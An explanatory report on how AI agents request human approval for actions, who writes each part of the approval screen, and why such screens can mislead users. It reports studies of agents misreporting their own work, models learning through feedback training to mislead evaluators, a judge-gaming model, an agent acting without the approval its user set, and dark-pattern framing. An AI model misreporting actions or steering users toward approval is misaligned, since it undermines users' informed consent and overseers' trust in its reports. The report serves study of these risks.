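# Risks when an AI agent designs the interface its user approves through

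## How agents ask for approval and who writes each part of the screen

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as opening files, running commands, filling in web pages and sending messages. The model only produces text. Some of that text is a *tool call*, an exact instruction to a program with arguments such as a recipient, a file or an amount. A surrounding program, called the host or client, carries out the instruction. A wrong call can delete a database or mail a salary list to strangers, so most agent products make the host stop before certain calls and ask a person. The *approval screen* is whatever the person sees at that moment, whether one line in a terminal or a full page with buttons.

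Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, looked at 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 of them ask a person to approve individual actions. They rate this as a strong safeguard because every sensitive action waits for explicit human consent, but also as a tiring one because a single coding task can bring up dozens of prompts. But a person can only consent to what the approval screen shows, and in many products the agent that makes the request also writes part of that screen.

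### From the agent's decision to the person's click

Suppose a user types "send Dana the third-quarter report" to an agent that has access to a mail account. The model finds the file, composes a message and produces a call along these lines:

```
send_email(
  to:         "dana@example.com",
  cc:         "partners-list@example.com",
  subject:    "Q3 report",
  attachment: "Q3_report_full.xlsx"
)
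```

Before any mail is sent, the host compares the call with its stored rules. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, first checks the rules that forbid calls, then the general permission mode, then the rules that allow them. If none of these decides the call, the host pauses the agent and passes the tool's name and arguments to a function that the application's developer wrote. Anthropic's guide *Handle approvals and user input* explains how to write this function, which draws the screen, waits for an answer and returns "allow" or "deny". If the function returns "allow", the mail is sent, and if it returns "deny", the model receives the reason and may try another way.

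So the person sees only as much of the tool call as the developer chooses to show. Anthropic's own samples differ in how much they include. One prints the tool's name, the full command and Claude's description of it, then asks "Allow this action? (y/n)". Another, meant only to illustrate the "approve" branch of the code, prints that Claude wants to use a certain tool and asks the same question without showing any arguments. For the email, the second sample would show that Claude wants to use `send_email` but would not mention the partners' list.

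A third party can influence whether an approval screen appears. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally asks before it edits files outside its working folder or uses the network. It also asks before calls to outside apps that carry a "destructive" label, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. That label comes with the tool, so the tool's author helps determine when Codex asks the user.

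### Five parts, several authors

An approval screen includes the tool call, the agent's description, the options, the default and the scope of the permission. These parts often have different authors, and the user usually can't tell who wrote which words.

The model writes the tool call, and the tool call alone determines what the computer does. (Strictly, the developer's function can still change the arguments after the person has answered. Anthropic offers this for purposes such as confining a command to a safe folder, and Claude does not learn of the change.)

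The *agent's description* is text the agent writes to explain the action, and it has no effect on what runs. In Claude Code, a request to run a shell command contains the command, a description for the human to read, and a time limit. A conscientious developer who displays the whole request will therefore show the description next to the command, and the two will look alike unless the developer marks the difference.

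OpenAI's Codex has a similar field, named `justification`. An earlier version of the model's standing instructions, preserved in a code change titled *refactoring with_escalated_permissions to use SandboxPermissions instead*, told the model to fill it with a "short, 1 sentence explanation" whenever it asked to run a command with wider permissions. Later wording asks for a short question to the user instead, such as whether they want to download and install what the project needs. This change gives the model's text a more central role in the approval prompt, because the user now answers a question the model wrote instead of reading its reason and answering the product's question.

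The developer usually writes the options, such as yes or no, or "once", "always" and "no". In the Agent Client Protocol's *Interface RequestPermissionRequest*, part of a standard that connects coding agents to code editors, the agent program instead sends the list of options with the tool call, and the editor presents them. The agent program here is the whole product, and a programmer may have fixed the list in advance, so this does not show that a model generates it. *v2 Permission Requests*, a proposal by a developer who signs as benbrandt, would make the next version require a title on every prompt and make the structured link to a tool call optional. A prompt could then be valid with a title, a description and no tool call to check them against.

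The model writes the options in Claude Code's clarifying questions. When a task allows several approaches, Claude can ask the user one to four multiple-choice questions, each with two to four options that have a label and an explanation. Anthropic tells developers that "Claude generates the questions and options" and that their role is to present them and return the answers. Developers cannot add their own questions to this flow, but they can add an "Other" choice with free text, which Anthropic suggests because Claude's options will not always cover what the user wants. A question about which database to use is not strictly a request for permission, but a user who picks "Send to Dana and the partners" from a list of three has approved an action from options the model chose.

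The *default* is what happens if the person changes nothing or does not answer. In Anthropic's terminal sample, any reply other than "y" counts as a refusal, so the developer has chosen a safe default. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open standard for connecting agents to outside tools, lets a tool's server interrupt a task to ask the user for information through a form. Under MCP's *Elicitation* (2026), the server writes the message explaining the request, the name and description of each field, the choices in each list and, optionally, a default value for every field. The host draws the form and, if it supports defaults, should fill them in. For the email, the form's server belongs to whoever published the mail connector, which may be neither the company behind the agent nor the company behind the mail service.

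The host must still show which server is asking, offer clear ways to decline and to cancel, and let the user review and change the answers before they go back. The protocol also forbids servers from requesting passwords or payment credentials through such a form. These rules protect the user's control over the answers, but no rule in the specification requires the host to check whether the message at the top of the form is true. The Agent Client Protocol has adapted the same scheme, except that the agent program, rather than a server, writes the form and its defaults.

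Scope is how far a permission reaches. A click may approve only this email, or every later email as well. An approval that also covers later actions of a similar kind is a *standing permission*. In Claude Code, the developer's function receives ready-made rules that it can offer under a button such as "always". Once a rule is saved, matching calls skip the prompt in future sessions. Codex saves rules based on the opening words of a command. OpenAI explains that, by default, a matching command then runs without a prompt and outside the sandbox, the restricted area that normally limits what Codex can access. The current instructions also let the model suggest which opening words to save, in which case the agent proposes the action, writes the question and drafts the rule that determines when it must ask again.

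### Three designs

Products combine these parts in roughly three ways, and they differ in how much room they leave the agent.

The simplest design is a fixed template that shows raw arguments. A programmer writes the labels once, and the host fills in the values from each tool call. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* gives the example of an expense card with the amount, a description, the requester's name and two buttons, "Approve" and "Reject". It advises developers to show exactly what the action will do, "including all arguments". *Trusted rendering*, a stricter version of this design, uses code the agent cannot influence to draw the screen from the tool call. A fixed template gives the agent little influence over how the request is presented, but it can still show the wrong values if the developer connects it incorrectly. In Cloudflare's sample code, the amount on the card is a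 placeholder zero, with a comment that the real figure would come from elsewhere. If a developer copied the sample without replacing the zero, managers would see every expense as $0. Raw arguments can also be hard to understand. Anyone can read an email address, but a long shell command may mean nothing to the person who has to approve it.

That difficulty is the best argument for the second design, a template with text written by the agent. The layout and buttons stay fixed while the model supplies an explanation in ordinary language. A user who cannot read the command is, in practice, approving that explanation. Codex's justification and Claude Code's command descriptions both follow this design. The clarifying questions are the extreme case, since the model fills every slot in the template.

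In the third design, a *generated interface*, a model composes the layout and controls each time, as well as the text. A2UI (Agent-to-User Interface) is an open format for doing this. The agent describes a screen as data, listing components such as cards, buttons and text fields, how they nest, and what they contain. The host application looks up each component in a catalog of types that its developers have approved and draws it in the application's own style. The project's stated uses include business agents that generate approval dashboards as needed.

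A2UI's developers put security first among their aims, and the design does provide one kind of security. The agent sends data and no program code, so a hostile or faulty model cannot run arbitrary software inside the application. But the catalog restricts only the kinds of parts the agent can use. The agent still chooses what the parts contain, what order they appear in and which of them stand out. A sample message in *What is A2UI?* includes a button that confirms a booking and marks it as "primary", the usual instruction to make a button prominent. In older software a designer decided which parts to emphasize, but here the agent does. Because the host draws the result in its native style, the user sees what looks like the application's own screen.

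MCP Apps, an official extension that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released in January, divides the work differently. The tool's server supplies a complete web page, and the host displays it in a sandboxed frame, isolated from the rest of the application. Claude, ChatGPT, Visual Studio Code and the open-source agent Goose were the first to support it. A programmer at the tool's maker has usually written the page beforehand, so it isn't quite "generated", but the effect on the user is similar because someone other than the host controls what the screen looks like. The announced uses include a contract tool in which people click to approve or flag clauses.

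The host can inspect the page before showing it, log every message between page and host, and require the user's explicit approval when the page tries to call a tool. This last safeguard is the most important for approvals because it puts the host's own screen between a button on the page and the action it triggers, but the announcement does not require hosts to use it. The page can also write into the model's working context. In the project's example, it adds a line reporting that the user selected option B. Whoever writes the page can therefore write both the question the user sees and the account of the answer that reaches the model.

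Developers can nest the two formats. Google describes placing an MCP App inside an A2UI component, so that the agent arranges the outer screen, the tool's maker fills a frame within it, and the host supplies the fonts and colors. A user who clicks "Approve" on that screen would have trouble telling who wrote the button.

### What shipped products do

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems, nearly all from research papers, that let individual users set permissions for an agent. They then tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex.

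Of the 21 proposals, 12 try to spare the user work, 11 express permissions in a formal language, and 12 enforce permissions deterministically, which here means that ordinary code or the user decides, not a model. None manages all three. Only three proposals rely on asking the user to judge actions as they come up.

Four of the five commercial agents, by contrast, asked the user about individual actions at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that a permission covered, and users could not turn the questions off or approve anything in advance. When products did not ask, they tended to decide in ways the user could not see or adjust. ChatGPT's agent mode, in which the model operates a remote browser, had no permission settings and took steps without asking, such as opening Gmail, that needed approval in chat mode. Codex offered an *automated reviewer*, a second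 model that approves or refuses the agent's actions in place of a person. It was off by default, and a user who switched it on had to accept it for every tool in the session.

Claude lets users mark each tool "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Michael and Roesner chose "Needs approval" for creating email drafts and asked for a draft. Claude created it without asking, and the browser's log showed the call tagged as requiring no approval. When they asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behavior on at least three occasions in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on July 2. They concluded that an automated reviewer was silently at work, but this is an inference, because they could not see inside the product and a model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence. They did directly observe that no approval screen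 appeared despite the "Needs approval" setting. An unsent draft does little harm, but the only stricter setting was to block the tool.

The sample is narrow, with five products from two companies, and vendors change these features often. Still, the pattern is hard to dismiss, and it seems to conflict with a claim by Wang and colleagues, based on slightly earlier data, that no deployed system relies on a language model alone to judge whether an action is safe.

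Michael and Roesner's categories cover how users state their permissions, how a system turns them into rules and how it enforces those rules, but not who writes the approval prompt. This gap reflects the field they surveyed. All but one of the 21 proposals assume that the agent and its provider mean no harm, and most of the proposals that describe an adversary focus on an agent that makes mistakes or follows planted instructions. They try to limit what such an agent can do, and very little of this work concerns what it might write on the screen when it asks for approval.

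### Dark patterns and consent

Research on how screens steer people long predates agents. A *dark pattern* is an interface design that steers people into choices they would not make if informed and free to choose. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010. In 2018, Colin Gray and colleagues sorted the examples into five main types that are still in use: nagging (asking repeatedly), obstruction (making one path harder than it needs to be), sneaking (hiding or delaying relevant information), interface interference (using layout, color, wording or preselected boxes to favor one choice) and forced action (demanding something unrelated before the user can continue).

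Types are useful for naming things but less useful for deciding whether a new screen is acceptable. To decide that, researchers ask how a design affects the person's choice. Arunesh Mathur and colleagues, who searched about 11,000 shopping websites for dark patterns in 2019, used several such tests. Four of them apply directly to the email for Dana.

| Test | What researchers ask | A failing version of the email screen |
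|---|---|---|
| Deception | Does the design create a false belief? | "Only Dana will receive this", when the call copies in a mailing list |
| Hidden information | Does it hide or delay something the person needs? | The copied addresses appear only after a click on "Details" |
| Unequal effort | Is one choice harder to make than the other? | One click sends the report; refusing means typing a reason |
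| Restricted choice | Does it remove options the person should have? | "Send now" and "Send in an hour", with no way to refuse |

None of the four depends on what the designer intended, which makes them easier to apply to agents, whose intentions are disputed. If a model leaves the mailing list out of its description because short descriptions usually omit such things, the person sees the same screen that a dishonest designer would have made.

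Most of the experimental evidence on dark patterns comes from shops, subscriptions and, above all, cookie banners. It applies to agents because an approval screen is also a consent screen, where a click allows someone else to do something, such as track a visitor or send an email. The side that needs approval has usually helped write the screen, and the person deciding often knows little about the matter beyond what the screen shows. If moving a button or rewording a sentence changes how many people accept tracking, there is reason to expect similar effects when an agent asks to send a file.

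The comparison has limits. A visitor to a news site mostly wants the banner gone, whereas an agent's user has asked for the task and has a reason to say yes. The stakes of a single click also vary far more with agents, from a harmless draft to a deleted database. A cookie banner shows every visitor the same text, so a researcher or regulator can take a screenshot and argue about it. An agent may write its request for one person on one occasion, and nobody else will see it unless the host keeps a copy.

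## Why an agent may produce a misleading approval screen

An agent can produce a misleading approval screen without intending to deceive anyone. The model may describe its action wrongly, or design the screen using habits it learned from the web. Its training may have rewarded text that gets people to agree. The company that deploys the agent may profit when users approve, and an outsider may have tampered with what the agent reads. Several of these causes can affect the same screen, but they need different remedies.

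Much of the evidence comes from work reports, the summaries that agents write after finishing a task, rather than from approval prompts. In both, a model describes its own actions to a person who must decide whether to accept them. But a report may cover hundreds of actions, while a prompt usually covers one, so error rates for reports probably overstate the problem for prompts.

### Mistakes and short summaries

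*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 work reports with the records of what the agents had done. The reports came from SWE-chat, a public collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. In 162 of them, or 37%, at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond what they supported, and 57 reports contained three or more such claims. The annotators judged each claim against the conversation and tool records that existed before the agent wrote the report, so the agents mostly had the information they needed to report accurately.

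The same researchers also collected cases in which an agent admitted a problem after a user challenged its claim. Some of these mistakes were trivial, such as when an agent added four to-do files to a folder of six and reported a total of 14. Another agent pushed a fix and reported production as "deployed and healthy", but the health check it relied on was for the previous version, and the new one had not started. If that agent had then asked for permission to close the incident, the user would have had little reason to refuse.

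A summary can also be accurate but too short. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analyzed 5,851 sessions from the same collection and found that an agent's final report referred to about one action in eleven. Some omission is reasonable, because users don't want a list of every file the agent opened. It is more worrying that the proportion was about the same whether or not the session later needed human correction. If agents chose what to mention by how much it mattered to the user, one might expect fuller reports from the sessions that went wrong.

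Many agents state a plan before they act, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared the plan with the actions and with the agent's report of what it did. In general the reports were no closer to the plan than to the actions, but the further the actions departed from the plan, the more the reports resembled it. The equivalent on an approval screen would be an agent that planned to send the report to Dana, added the partners' list along the way, and then asked for permission to "send the report to Dana".

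A model that generates an interface can also be wrong about what it has built. *Design Theater* (Imteyaz, Imteyaz et al., 2026) tested five tools that build interfaces from a written request (ChatGPT, Claude, Firebase Studio, Vercel v0 and Bolt) on 24 design tasks each. The tools explain their designs as they work, in statements such as "I will include keyboard-navigable tabs". Two evaluators checked each concrete statement against the finished interface and gave it one point if the tool had built the feature, half a point if it had partly built it, and none otherwise. The average score was 0.75 overall and 0.66 on tasks about how an interface behaves. Scores by tool ranged from 0.53 for Firebase Studio to 0.87 for Claude.

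Imteyaz and colleagues also designed each task to require two established design principles without naming them, to test whether the tools would recognize the need. The behavioral principles included showing the system's status, letting users back out, and helping them prevent or recover from errors, all of which an approval screen needs. ChatGPT implemented 6 of the 16 behavioral principles, Claude, Bolt and Vercel v0 implemented one each, and Firebase Studio implemented none. The tools were building websites rather than approval dialogs, and nobody had explicitly asked them for a way to cancel. But a host that lets a model compose its approval screens would also rely on the model to recognize what users need without being told.

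Improvements in agents' general ability haven't clearly made their reports about their own work more accurate. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang et al., 2026) examined 20,574 real sessions and found that the rate at which agents departed from what developers wanted fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of the remaining cases. That share rose in both code editors and terminals, although neither rise was statistically significant on its own. Because the overall rate fell, false reports may also have become less frequent, so the trend shows only that agents improved faster at other things.

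### Design habits learned from the web

Language models learn to write interface code from existing pages, many of which contain dark patterns. A model might therefore give an approval screen a glowing "Accept" button and a faint "No thanks" by default.

*Deception at Scale* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,080 shopping components built by four models that were near the top of public rankings in early 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3). The components covered 15 types, including search panels, shopping carts, deal banners and forms for joining or canceling a membership. Each model built each type six times under each of three sets of instructions. The baseline asked only for a realistic component. The business version added nine goals, such as maximizing sales and minimizing abandoned carts, and the user version added seven usability rules, such as making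 functions visible and giving clear feedback.

The models also had to explain their choices of color and layout, what would make the component appear, and what users could do with it. A team of interaction designers then labeled the dark patterns, and the analysis included only those that at least two of the designers found in the same component.

| Instructions | Components with at least one dark pattern |
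|---|---|
| User interests | 46.7% |
| Baseline | 52.5% |
| Business interests | 68.3% |

The increase under business goals was statistically significant, but the decrease under user interests was not. Chen and colleagues suggest that usability rules can themselves encourage steering. Some models, for example, cited high visibility to justify vivid sales banners. A developer who tells an agent to make its approval screens "clear and efficient" could get a large, bright "Approve" button for the same reason.

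Whether a component contained a dark pattern depended more on its type than on the instructions. All 72 deal banners contained one, as did 96% of membership sign-ups and 82% of cancellation forms, compared with 7% of order-tracking displays and 6% of search panels. Dark patterns were most common where real shops try to get a commitment. An approval screen resembles a sign-up form more than a search panel, because it is also meant to get the user to agree.

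These percentages depend on a broad definition. Interface interference made up 63% of the patterns found, and its most common form was color used to prompt an action, such as a red or green button that, according to the model's explanation, would create urgency or a positive feeling. Many people would call that ordinary marketing. Asking the models for explanations probably raised the count too, since the annotators could use a stated motive to classify an ambiguous color. It is harder to excuse the 31 cases in which the design gave users no way to undo a step, or the cancellation forms that offered only to "pause" the membership.

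An earlier experiment shows how such patterns build up over a conversation. In *Create a Fear of Missing Out* (Krauß, McGill and colleagues, 2024), 20 people used ChatGPT to build pages for an imaginary shoe shop. They first requested a plain product page or checkout, then twice asked for changes that would sell more of the shop's own shoe or bring in more newsletter subscribers. They could not request particular design elements or use words such as "force".

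Six of the 20 first pages contained a dark pattern. After the two rounds of changes, all 20 did, with an average of five per page. These included invented customer reviews, false discounts and preselected newsletter boxes. Krauß and colleagues found only one warning in all 20 conversations, a remark that preselecting the newsletter box "needs to be handled carefully to avoid negative reactions". In a small check with the same prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced similar patterns and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sometimes failed to make the changes it had proposed, produced fewer.

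The prompts were neutral about design but not about purpose, since one participant asked for changes that would leave people "more tempted to sign up". The six first pages are therefore a better measure of what the models do by default, and their 30% is well below the 52.5% baseline in the larger audit. The difference may come from the models, the types of page or the stricter labeling of color. Both studies still found a substantial number of dark patterns before anyone had mentioned a business goal.

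Newer models are much better at building interfaces. Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative UI* that a modern model can build a custom interface for almost any prompt, and that people rated the results as at least comparable to a human expert's work in half of the cases. The researchers measured quality largely by which version people preferred, and people may well prefer a screen that steers them.

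Current models can produce convincing dark patterns on request. For *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) used models to help write 123 of them for real consumer websites, and most of the 29 people who used the altered sites did not notice that researchers had added anything. It is less clear whether the latest models still add such patterns without being asked. Lin's *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?* proposes an audit of newer interface builders to find out.

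Instructions can make dark patterns less common, at least in some models. Chen and colleagues ran a second round with six component types and two models. A prompt based on human values, including informed consent, privacy and autonomy, reduced the share of components with a dark pattern from 54% to 39%, and telling the models to avoid deceptive design reduced it to 49%. The differences between the prompts were not statistically significant overall. All the improvement under the values prompt came from Gemini, whose count fell from 22 of 36 components to 11, while DeepSeek's stayed at 17.

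### Training that rewards a yes

Developers usually refine a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's answers (or a second model predicts how people would rate them), and an algorithm makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This training may lead an agent to produce misleading approval screens.

Suppose a developer counts a user's approval as success. The agent earns a reward of 1 when the user says yes and 0 otherwise. For an action *a* with a description *d*, the average reward is then the probability of a yes:

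reward(*a*, *d*) = P(yes | *a*, *d*)

An agent can raise this number by proposing a better action or by describing the same action more attractively, and the algorithm cannot tell these apart. With the action held fixed, training favors an attractive description over a plain one whenever

P(yes | *a*, attractive) > P(yes | *a*, plain).

The formula has no separate term for whether the description is true. A false or incomplete description affects the reward only if some users notice the problem and refuse because of it.

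Suppose that 60 of 100 users approve the email to Dana when the description mentions the partners' list, and 95 approve when it leaves the list out, while the other five check the recipients and refuse. Over many requests, the algorithm would make the omission more common, even though the email is still just as bad an idea and no one at the company wanted this result. An agent can also win more approvals just by choosing which facts to include, even if every sentence in the description is true.

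The argument depends on what the developer rewards. If the developer rewards good task outcomes, or users' opinions a week later, many misleading descriptions will no longer earn more reward than accurate ones. A developer can also check each description against the tool call and penalize discrepancies. But immediate human judgments are easy to collect, and later outcomes are often hard to trace to one sentence on a screen.

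In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models with human feedback in a fairly standard way, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each of the models' answers was correct. The tasks were programming problems and questions about long passages. Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

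Nobody had instructed the models to mislead, but they had learned to defend wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people were likely to try. The models were small by current standards, and the evaluators worked under time pressure. But people using an approval screen are also under time pressure, and most will spend far less than three minutes on it.

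In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and said it believed this and other changes had together weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check. The case shows that rewarding a model for users' approval can change a widely used product in a direction its maker did not want, although flattery is not the same as a false account of an action.

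Training can also reduce misreporting. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) describes rewarding the model for admitting that it could not finish coding tasks that were partly or wholly impossible. In conversations typical of real ChatGPT use, OpenAI then found that 2.1% of replies from GPT-5's reasoning model misrepresented its reasoning or actions, compared with 4.8% for the earlier model o3. These figures are far below the 37% in coding reports, but the measures differ. A coding report can make dozens of claims, and Yang and colleagues counted any unsupported one, whether or not the model's reasoning suggested that it "knew" the claim was unsupported.

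The same incentive can appear with no person involved, when another model gives the rewards. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a 2026 system in which a model learned to predict the results of an agent's actions. The model began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its score from the judging model without making the predictions more accurate.

Some model judges are harder to mislead. In another test that Yang and colleagues cite, a version of GPT-4 preferred a fixed persuasive text with no information about the task in fewer than 1% of comparisons. Judging an agent's claims about its own work may be harder. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model to decide whether such claims matched the action log, then checked 99 of the claims by hand. The model accepted 66, but they found only 36 supported, so they drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. A developer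 who based an agent's training rewards on verdicts like these would reward many unsupported claims.

### The interest of whoever deploys the agent

The company that deploys an agent usually writes the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. When Chen and colleagues put their nine business goals in the system prompt, the total number of dark patterns rose from 294 to 504, although none of the goals mentioned deception. Interface interference accounted for five-sixths of the increase. So a company can get a manipulative screen without asking for one, and its managers may never find out why the screen looks as it does.

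A travel company that earns a commission has a reason to want the more expensive fare approved. A company that sells an agent as a way to save time has a weaker but more general reason to want quick approval, because every refusal or long pause makes the product seem less useful. It may prefer short prompts that are easy to approve, and permissions that last.

Vendors also have commercial reasons to avoid misleading screens. Bad approvals lead to refunds, complaints and canceled contracts, and no vendor wants the publicity of its agent deleting a customer's database. These consequences should deter a company most when the harm is large, quick and easy to trace. They are a much weaker deterrent when the agent gets approval to share a few contacts with an advertiser or add a small monthly charge. Commercial pressure therefore seems more likely to distort the screens for minor requests than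 for catastrophic ones.

The history of online shops suggests that suppliers will serve this demand. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur et al., 2019) also identified outside companies that supplied dark patterns to shops, often as ready-made add-ons. One company had a page titled "Fake it till you make it", which advertised that it could create fake orders. For agents, the comparable suppliers are the companies that publish connectors and embedded pages.

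### Manipulation from outside

Researchers have shown that an outsider can lead an agent to present a harmful action as harmless. The description of the action may then look normal, and the model may have no information that contradicts it.

Ordinary websites can have a weaker version of this effect. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) tested web agents on 700 tasks that contained dark patterns. The patterns steered the agents to the unwanted result in more than 70% of the tasks, compared with an average of 31% for people. Larger models and models that reasoned for longer were more susceptible. An agent that has accepted a shop's framing may repeat it when it asks the user to approve a payment, for example by calling a preselected insurance policy part of the ticket.

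The person approving might catch this, but people and agents share some weaknesses. In SusBench, Guo and colleagues compared 29 people with five agents. Both groups avoided preselected options, tricky wording and hidden information less than half the time, but did well against cruder methods, such as fake popularity and buttons that shame the user for refusing. The gap between people and agents was much smaller than in DECEPTICON, perhaps because the tasks and sites differed. If the smaller gap is more accurate, human review will be weakest against the same tricks that fooled the agent.

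### How to tell the causes apart

A single misleading description rarely reveals its cause. A large set of descriptions might, because the causes predict different patterns.

| Cause | Which way the screens should lean | What should change the lean |
|---|---|---|
| Plain error | No consistent direction: some risky actions look safe and some safe ones look risky | The model's ability and the complexity of the action |
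| Design habit | Toward whatever similar web pages promote, often "accept" or "continue" | The type of screen |
| Reward for approval | Toward yes, most of all where users cannot check | The amount and kind of feedback training |
| Deployer's interest | Toward the actions that pay the deployer | The system prompt |
| Outside manipulation | Toward one particular action that benefits the outsider | The content the agent has read |

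The available data don't establish whether agents' false claims usually favor approval. Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that users had disputed and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported, and 69% of them overstated what the work had achieved. But users are more likely to dispute overstatements than understatements. A developer will object if a bug reported as fixed reappears, but has no reason to write back if a fix the agent doubted turns out to work. The random sample of 435 reports avoids this bias, but Yang and colleagues give only the number of unfaithful claims in it, not whether they overstated or understated the work.

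Even if an agent's screens were biased toward approval, that would not prove that rewards caused the bias, because mistakes can also be biased in one direction. For example, a report that drifts toward the original plan will usually look tidier than the work was, because the plan contains none of the failures and detours that came later. A model could make that error without ever having been rewarded for getting a user's approval.

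Researchers can separate the causes better by holding the tool call fixed and changing one thing at a time. Comparing descriptions of the same actions before and after feedback training, much as Wen and colleagues did with answers, would measure the effect of rewards. Changing only the system prompt, as Chen and colleagues did, would measure the deployer's influence. For work reports, Yang and colleagues suggest comparing overstated, faithful and overcautious reports of the same recorded work, and scoring accuracy separately from the task. The overcautious version is needed because a model that loses points only for false claims can score well by saying very little.

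If reward distorts an agent's descriptions, they should be least accurate for the actions users most often reject, even when those actions are simple to describe. This is because an attractive description gains the most over a plain one when users would usually refuse the plain one. Ordinary mistakes, by contrast, should be most common for the actions that are hardest to describe.

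## How wording and emphasis change what people approve

A person can approve an action under one accurate description and refuse it under another. Suppose a user asks an agent to free disk space, and the agent finds 50 weekly backups that have no copies elsewhere. It prepares a tool call that permanently deletes the 38 oldest. Each request below gives the number of backups that would be deleted and kept, the space freed, and the fact that the deletion can't be undone.

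| Request | Buttons |
|---|---|
| Permanently delete 38 of 50 weekly backups. This frees 212 GB. The 12 newest will remain. | "Delete" and "Don't delete", same size and color |
| Your storage is ready for a cleanup! Recover 212 GB and keep your 12 most recent weekly backups. The 38 older ones will retire permanently. | "Clean up now", large and blue; "Keep the clutter", small and gray |
| Destroy 38 of your 50 weekly backups. You will never again be able to restore a file from more than 12 weeks ago. This frees 212 GB and leaves 12 backups. | "Destroy backups", small and red; "Keep my backups safe", large and green |

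The second request presents the deletion as a gain. It opens with the space the user gets back and mentions the loss last. "Cleanup" and "retire" are euphemisms for deletion. The confident word "ready" suggests that someone has checked whether anybody needs the old backups, but the agent has only looked at their dates. The approval button stands out, and the label on the other button makes refusal sound like a bad habit, a trick designers call confirmshaming.

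The third request pushes just as hard toward refusal, and it would mislead a user whose old backups are junk. Even the first is slanted, because its writer chose "delete" over "remove" and put the 38 before the 12. Any description involves choices like these, so neutrality is a hard standard to apply. A more practical standard is whether the person would make the same choice after reading another accurate description of the same action.

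### Gains and losses

People often fail that test. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programs for fighting a hypothetical disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first program would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 read about the same programs in terms of deaths. The first would leave 400 people dead, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would.

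When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72% of respondents chose the program with a guaranteed result, compared with 22% when the same outcomes were described as deaths. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

They explained it by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life or dollar counts for a little less than the one before. The square root is a crude stand-in for this kind of felt value:

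- Lives saved: the certain program is worth √200 ≈ 14.1, and the gamble is worth ⅓ × √600 ≈ 8.2. The certain program looks better.
- Deaths: the certain program costs √400 = 20, and the gamble costs ⅔ × √600 ≈ 16.3. The gamble looks better.

The programs are the same in both lines, and only the reference point changes, from "everyone dies" to "nobody dies". In the backup example, approval looks like a gain in the second request, where the reference point is a full disk, and like a loss in the third, where it is a full set of backups. Tversky and Kahneman also held that a loss generally feels larger than an equal gain, which strengthens the effect of the reference point.

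The finding has replicated well, though the effect is probably smaller than the original numbers suggest. FORRT's online record of replications lists four attempts for *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, all successful, though one tested a different problem from the same paper. A large replication in 2014 found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which is roughly the gap between 63% and 37% and about half the size of the original. The psychologist David Mandel suggested that the effect came from loose language, since a reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. Joe and Leif reran the problem with precise wording and still found the effect, as they report in *Exactly* (2013), a post on the statistics blog Data Colada.

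An approval screen rarely offers a choice between a sure thing and a gamble, so these percentages don't apply directly. Tversky and Kahneman also describe a study whose wording may be closer to what an agent would write. In that unpublished study, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, people considered an imaginary vaccine that cut their chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. They liked it more when it was described as fully effective against one of two equally common strains than when it was described as effective in half of cases. The overall protection was the same, but the preferred wording presented it as the complete removal of one risk.

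An agent could also mislead a user by accident. If it described the backup deletion by saying "This carries no risk for any file in your current projects," the statement would be true, but it would reassure the user about files that were never in danger and wouldn't mention the ones that are.

### Pressure, shame and confusing questions

*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) tested steering on people who believed they were deciding about their own money, whereas the students in the disease experiment knew that nothing depended on their answers. Almost 2,000 American adults filled in a survey about privacy. The researchers then falsely told them that they had been enrolled in an identity-theft protection plan, which would be free at first and cost a monthly fee later. They could accept or decline it. Nobody paid, and the researchers explained the deception afterward,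 according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*.

Luguri and Strahilevitz randomly assigned each person to one of three versions:

- The control version had an "Accept" button and a "Decline" button.
- The mild version offered "Accept and continue (recommended)" or "Other options". People who looked for a way out then had to state that they did not want to protect their data, and to pick a reason from a list that made most reasons sound foolish.
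- The aggressive version added screens about the dangers of identity theft, made people wait before they could move on, and ended with a confusingly worded question.

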